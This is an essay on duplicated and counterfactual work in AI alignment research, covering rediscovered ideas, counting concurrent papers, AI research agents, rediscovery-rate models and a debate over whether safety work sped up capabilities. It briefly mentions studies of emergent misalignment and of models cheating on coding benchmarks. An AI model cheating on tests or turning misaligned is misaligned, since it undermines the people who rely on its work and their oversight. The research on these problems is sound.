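Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts in early 2023 that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community were too isolated from the rest of machine learning, and that they had reinvented or renamed ideas that others had studied for years. One of his examples was superposition, the idea that a network stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Casper thought this overlapped heavily with existing research on "entangled" representations. He also compared attempts to reverse-engineer a network's algorithms with program synthesis, the established field of finding programs that produce a given behavior.

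The main reply is that the new terms differ in meaning from the old ones. People who worked on disentanglement mostly tried to train networks in which each unit stood for one thing. Superposition is a more specific hypothesis, that ordinary networks lack this property because they represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to overlap. The hypothesis also suggested the remedy that sparse autoencoders use, which is to look for a larger set of features that are rarely active at the same time.

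Casper's complaint and the reply are compatible, because researchers can rediscover a problem under a new name and still add a useful hypothesis about it. The complaint also shows a limit of experimental work, since shared models and datasets make it easy to notice that a colleague has just done the same experiment but don't help anyone find a 1997 paper that uses different words.

### Counting concurrent work

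Researchers often note in their papers that someone else was doing similar work at the same time. Counting these statements could measure duplication in alignment research, but no such count seems to exist.

To count duplicated work, researchers could take a random sample of empirical alignment papers from each year since 2020 and find every passage that calls other work concurrent, independent or simultaneous. Two people would read both papers and judge whether they share a question, a method and a result. They would then check the dates, the authors, the acknowledgments and any earlier paper that both teams had followed up. Using the approach of Jurgens and colleagues, researchers could train a program on the hand-labeled examples to extend the count to thousands of papers. Such passages would be rare, so the readers would have to search by keyword to collect enough examples, as Jurgens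 and colleagues did for unusual kinds of citation.

A small trial shows why the reading matters. The two papers on inoculation prompting and the one from OpenAI explicitly call six works concurrent.

| Paper | Work it calls concurrent | What overlaps | Kind of duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues | The technique and its explanation | Independent invention |
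| Wichers and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | The technique and its explanation | Same pair as above |
| Wichers and colleagues | Azarbal and colleagues | A version of the technique | None (three shared authors) |
| Wang and colleagues | Soligo and colleagues | A direction that controls misalignment | Parallel follow-up |
| Wang and colleagues | Turner and colleagues | Misalignment from other kinds of data | Parallel follow-up |
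| Wang and colleagues | Chua and colleagues | Misalignment in reasoning models | Parallel follow-up |

The six statements describe one independent invention and three partial overlaps, two of which involve the same rival team, since Soligo and Turner worked together. A program that counted the word "concurrent" would exaggerate the duplication several times over. These papers are also a poor sample because they drew attention through their overlaps.

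Even a careful count would miss teams that gave up when someone else published first, though a survey like Hagstrom's would reach them. The count could also rise for reasons unrelated to duplication, such as a new habit of politeness or better tools for finding related papers. To learn whether shared methods matter, the researchers would have to compare empirical papers with conceptual ones from the same years and adjust for how many people did each kind of work.

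### AI research agents

By 2026, AI agents were leading some alignment research. If many researchers let the same model choose their projects, they may end up with the same project, even if they would have chosen differently on their own.

Language models tend to repeat themselves. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) that only about 200 of the 4,000 research ideas a model produced on a topic were distinct. If all 200 were equally common, two random ideas would match one time in 200, and a hundred people who each took one idea from the model would form about 25 matching pairs. There would be more matches if some ideas came up more often than others. Nobody has asked 4,000 researchers the same question, so we don't know how much better people would do. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because *Artificial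 Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

Models can also repeat old work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals, and reported that 24 percent closely followed or borrowed heavily from existing papers without credit. The experts were looking for copying, and the same search might also have found it in proposals written by people. These studies also used models that are now well out of date.

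AI agents could also reduce duplication. A laboratory that runs a thousand agents can keep a list of their projects and stop two of them from doing the same one. Nobody does this for a thousand independent researchers. An agent can also compare a new result with thousands of old papers by meaning instead of keyword, which might have led the forum's members to the earlier work on program equilibrium. But rival laboratories don't usually share their lists. We might therefore see less repetition within each laboratory, fewer unnoticed rediscoveries, and more simultaneous duplication between laboratories.

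Mathematics provides a striking example. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed a problem now known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities that we can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are almost the same:

det A = Σ sgn(σ) a₁σ₍₁₎ a₂σ₍₂₎ … aₙσ₍ₙ₎

perm A = Σ a₁σ₍₁₎ a₂σ₍₂₎ … aₙσ₍ₙ₎

Each sum runs over all the ways σ of picking one number from every row and column, and the only difference is that the determinant gives half of the terms a minus sign. Fast methods compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³ or more slowly. If VP ≠ VNP, no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n.

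On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The companies may not have finished their proofs at the same time, since a company with a finished proof has every reason to publish as soon as a rival does. But OpenAI probably started its proof before seeing Anthropic's, so a proof would probably have appeared soon even if only one of the companies had worked on it.

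This kind of duplication fits Kuhn's argument, since specialists agreed on what the problem was, why it mattered and what would count as a solution. But they had agreed on this for more than forty years without anyone solving the problem. The tools probably made the difference, since AI wrote both proofs. In the pair-counting model, the expected number of pairs who both succeed depends on the square of each team's chance of success, so it stays close to zero while a problem is too hard for everyone and rises quickly once several teams acquire similar tools. A more capable generation of models could therefore cause a burst of multiples in a field even if its members agree no more than before.

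In alignment, the bursts are most likely where researchers have already turned a concern into a measurable task, such as reducing how often a model cheats on a standard set of coding problems. A question like what it would mean for an agent to be well behaved has no formal statement that a proof checker could test. If two companies' models answered it on the same day, people would first have to argue about whether the answers were the same.

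## What a low rate of duplication says about a contribution's value

A result that is very hard to replace may still benefit nobody. Seventeen years before William Stanley Jevons, Hermann Heinrich Gossen published his rule about spending, but his few readers didn't use it, so economists gained almost nothing from having it early. To judge what a contribution is worth, we need to know whether anyone else would have found the result, how soon, and whether anyone would have used it. A field's rate of duplication helps us guess the first two, but not the third.

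### Years gained and the chance of use

Let V be the value of having a result for one year if people use it, T the number of years by which the contribution brings it forward, and U the chance that people take it up. Counterfactual impact is then roughly

V × T × U.

If nobody else would ever have found the result, T is the number of years for which it stays useful.

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. One is an empirical question that many teams are working on, such as why a new training method makes models cheat less. Another team will probably answer it six months after she does, and most people in the field would use her answer. The other is a conceptual question that nobody else is working on. She thinks it would otherwise go unanswered for 20 years, but that there is only a one-in-ten chance anyone will use her answer. The numbers are invented, and to keep the comparison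 simple, the example assumes the two answers are equally valuable.

| Project | Value per year | Years brought forward | Chance of uptake | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded empirical question | 10 | 0.5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Unshared conceptual question | 10 | 20 | 10% | 20 |

The conceptual question is worth much more in this comparison, but it would be worth less if its chance of uptake were below 2.25 percent. Few people can tell in advance whether an unusual idea has a 10 percent or a 2 percent chance of catching on.

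She may also be wrong that nobody shares her question. *PSA* claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. A reply to the post calls this a significant overstatement and would also count people who try to make current models more honest, since they are learning how to supervise AI systems. How many rivals she has depends on which of these people might have reached the same answer.

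### Clancy's extrapolation

Clancy uses the scooping surveys and similar data to estimate how long a result would have to wait if its discoverer dropped it. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being scooped in that time. If the chance p that someone else publishes the idea stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published it after t years is

(1 − p)ᵗ.

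If p is the chance that someone else publishes an idea in a given year, the probability that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 67 percent when p is 2 percent and 54 percent when p is 3 percent. If the same total risk is spread over a two-year project, the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. But if p is 10 percent, as it might be for an important paper, the probability falls to 12 percent. It would take 27 years for half of all ideas to be published at 2.5 percent a year, and less than seven years at 10 percent.

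The chance of duplication is unlikely to stay constant. It may rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as a field moves on to other things. Nobody seems to have proved Camille Jordan's theorem of 1870 again until 1979, when two mathematicians did so independently. The chance seems to have stayed near zero for a century and then risen sharply. It can also start high and then fall, if the most likely rivals are already working on the problem. If none of them has solved it after a few years, they may give up, and perhaps nobody will take their place.

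The forecast depends heavily on whether an idea's yearly chance of being published changes over time. If the chance stays at 2.5 percent, about 60 percent of ideas are still unpublished after 20 years. If it starts at 2.5 percent, that share would be about 7 percent if the chance doubles every five years and about 84 percent if it halves every five years. In a growing field like alignment research, we expect the chance to rise as more people join, unless the newcomers all work on other problems.

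Clancy also doubts that all ideas are equally likely to be published. Suppose a tenth of them are popular and have a 16 percent chance of being published each year, while the rest have a 1 percent chance. The average is still 2.5 percent, but after 20 years about 74 percent of all ideas are unpublished, compared with 3 percent of the popular ones. A field's average rate can therefore be a poor guide to the chance that any one idea will be published.

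These forecasts are hard to check because people who might have rediscovered a published result usually read about it instead. Patent records suggest that inventors reinvent at most about 8 percent of patented inventions in the following decade. The figure could be too low, since many people search the records and drop ideas that are already patented, or too high, since some applicants may have copied the earlier invention.

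The Cold War provides a longer test, because it partly separated Soviet mathematicians from American ones. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a Soviet mathematician that researchers there had done a lot of work on such problems. This fits a low yearly chance of rediscovery. But if the two sides had been completely isolated, a yearly chance of 2 to 3 percent would imply that Americans were unaware of most Soviet results. Clancy notes that the Soviet collapse had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or both sides may have found them.

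### How faster AI research changes the wait

AI research agents could make all of these waits much shorter. If they let a field do ten times as much research each year, spread over the same problems as before, the 27-year wait would shrink to 2.7 years. In the invented example, both projects would lose nine-tenths of their impact, and the conceptual question would still be the better choice.

A later speedup in research would change the choice. Suppose that in three years, AI agents will be able to answer either question almost immediately. Work on the crowded question still brings its answer forward by six months, so its impact is still 4.5. Work on the conceptual question brings its answer forward by three years instead of twenty, so its impact falls from 20 to 3.

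However, AI agents may not become good at both kinds of work at the same time. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares empirical alignment research to normal science and warns that some other alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. If people can't tell good conceptual answers from bad ones, a thousand agents producing them may not shorten the wait much. The value of getting an answer early also depends on which years it saves. Three years could be worth a great deal if companies build very powerful systems during them.

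Anyone who expects AI to take over research should apply this reasoning to every project, including their own. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this point about alignment work and work to prevent AI systems from getting into conflicts that cause vast suffering. People sometimes dismiss the work on conflict because later AI could do it, but exempt alignment work, arguing that humans have to get the first systems right. According to the post, early choices also seem to affect whether AI systems tend toward conflict. The post grants that alignment work is probably more likely to make a counterfactual difference, but argues that people exaggerate the gap.

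### Ideas that look important only afterwards

Clancy concludes that the fragile ideas are those "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, nobody else may succeed for a very long time. John Muth's proposal about forecasts, which economists neglected for ten years, seems to have been such an idea.

This is the best argument for working on something nobody else is working on, but it is hard to act on because, before the work is done, an idea whose importance will show only later looks much like one that will never matter. Most unduplicated work may be unduplicated because nobody needs it. Even if Richard Cantillon's theory of prices was as good as Niehans believes, it would have had little effect, because later economists neither understood nor repeated it.

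Multiplying a field's average wait for rediscovery by its average chance of uptake can seriously overstate the value of a typical contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of a field's results are useless and would otherwise wait 40 years for another discoverer, while one in ten is useful and would wait two. The average wait is 36.2 years and the chance of uptake is 10 percent, so multiplying them suggests that a typical contribution gives the world 3.6 extra years of use. The true average is 0.2 years, because the long waits all belong to results that nobody uses. The same mistake is possible wherever people are slow to rediscover things they don't want.

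Alignment researchers disagree about whether this applies to agent foundations. In the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (Ngo, 2026), one person has the impression that not much has come out of the field. Another doubts that it has much connection to the AI systems now in development, and calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The second commenter helped create the field, and the paper on programs that cooperate by proof cites them for its main result, so their doubt is fairly strong testimony.

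Richard Ngo, who wrote the post, replies that people would once have thought physics or life too complicated for theories as simple as Newton's or Darwin's. Another commenter adds that hardly anyone has seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence. Scientists can take decades to recognize an important idea, so ten years in which nobody uses an idea is weak evidence that it is useless. But anyone with a neglected theory could make this argument. A researcher can get better evidence by asking the people who would use a result what they would do differently if they had it.

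### Choosing research by its expected effect

The value V can also be negative. If a result speeds up something harmful, a contribution that is hard to replace is worse, because nobody else would have caused the harm so soon. Many alignment researchers worry about this because a technique that makes AI systems easier to direct can also make them more useful and attract investment in more powerful ones. For years, a common rule was to choose work expected to advance alignment more than capabilities.

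Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, attacks the practice of choosing work by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that researchers there used this rule to justify helping to build the most capable systems of the time. There are many ways to imagine what would have happened otherwise, so someone who wants a prestigious job can nearly always find one that makes taking it look helpful. He also blames other alignment researchers for being too reluctant to criticize powerful people who did this.

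Suppose, for example, that a project's benefit to alignment is worth 10 a year and the harm from faster capabilities is 8 a year. A researcher who assumes that she brings the benefit forward by two years, and that someone else would have caused the harm anyway, gets a total of +20. If she assumes she brings both forward by two years, she gets +4. If she assumes she brings the benefit forward by one year and the harm by two, she gets −6. All three assumptions may seem reasonable, and nobody can observe which is right. One commenter calls it accounting fraud to treat only the good effects of one's work as counterfactual.

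Ngo's main example is the development of chatbots. He suspects that the team that launched ChatGPT thought someone else would launch a similar product if they didn't. But the people most likely to do so were at DeepMind and Anthropic, and many of them also said they were motivated by alignment. Each of three such teams could truthfully say that it was easy to replace, even if all three together made chatbots arrive years earlier. Ngo compares this to investors who believe the market is in a bubble but plan to sell just before it bursts. Their decisions depend on each other, and their investments make the bubble bigger.

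He therefore advises researchers to act as if they were choosing for many people besides themselves, and to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on. He prefers research that aims at deep scientific understanding, done by people who have shown integrity. *Defining alignment research* likewise recommends work that tries to understand how neural networks function rather than just make them work.

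Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, gave the most detailed defense in the replies. He acknowledges that he would have made many of the choices Ngo criticizes, and that he should change course if they made things worse. But he thinks Ngo has counted the harms without carefully counting the benefits. AI systems could have been as capable as they are now and much more willing to cause havoc, or they could have lacked the written reasoning that people can monitor. Marks also thinks that solving alignment problems will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. So alignment work may have been worth doing even though it sped up capabilities.

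Ngo answers that things may have gone better than expected through luck, and that nobody can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals Marks asks about. That warning is fair, but it also limits his own case. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and argues only that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power. Showing that they did produce the opposite still requires saying what would have happened without them. A commenter on his earlier post makes this objection and suggests that capabilities may have been easier to advance than alignment.

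It is also unclear how much time the companies could have gained by holding back. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* points out that less cautious rivals were close behind. On an index of AI capabilities, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 was one point behind OpenAI's o3-pro. But these rivals could learn from the leaders' published work and products, and might have taken much longer without them. One commenter guesses that people concerned with AI safety sped up AI by two to four years at most.

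In another reply, a commenter called Raemon applies replaceability to alignment itself. Companies have a commercial reason to fix problems that they and their customers can see, so they will probably fix them without help from people motivated by safety. Problems that are hard to see or explain get less attention, and progress on them is harder to replace. Raemon accepts that progress on hidden problems is difficult, but thinks even a record of which approaches fail would be useful. Someone else objects that a company may see a problem well enough to work on it but still not slow down while it remains unsolved. In that case, extra work on an obvious problem could matter a great deal even if somebody would have done it eventually.

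The participants also disagree about what should replace estimates of expected effect. Ngo wants people to treat any appeal to a hard-to-evaluate counterfactual as a rationalization unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. The commenter Lukas agrees that such reasoning is hard and that rationalization is probably common, but he sees no great alternative. He worries that a strict norm would demand too much conformity and rule out good strategies. A commenter on the earlier post notes that people can also rationalize by choosing the rules and virtues that suit them. The best answer in that exchange is that a group's rules are hard to change once adopted, whereas evidence about consequences changes all the time, so people can always use it to excuse a change of plan.

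"Nobody else would do this" is as easy to rationalize as "someone else would do it anyway". A researcher who enjoys conceptual work has a motive to believe that her question is important and that nobody else would answer it. She could test these beliefs by writing down, before she starts, who else might publish the result, when, and who would use it. If other people keep publishing such results sooner than she predicted, or nobody uses hers, she should lower her estimate of the next project's value.
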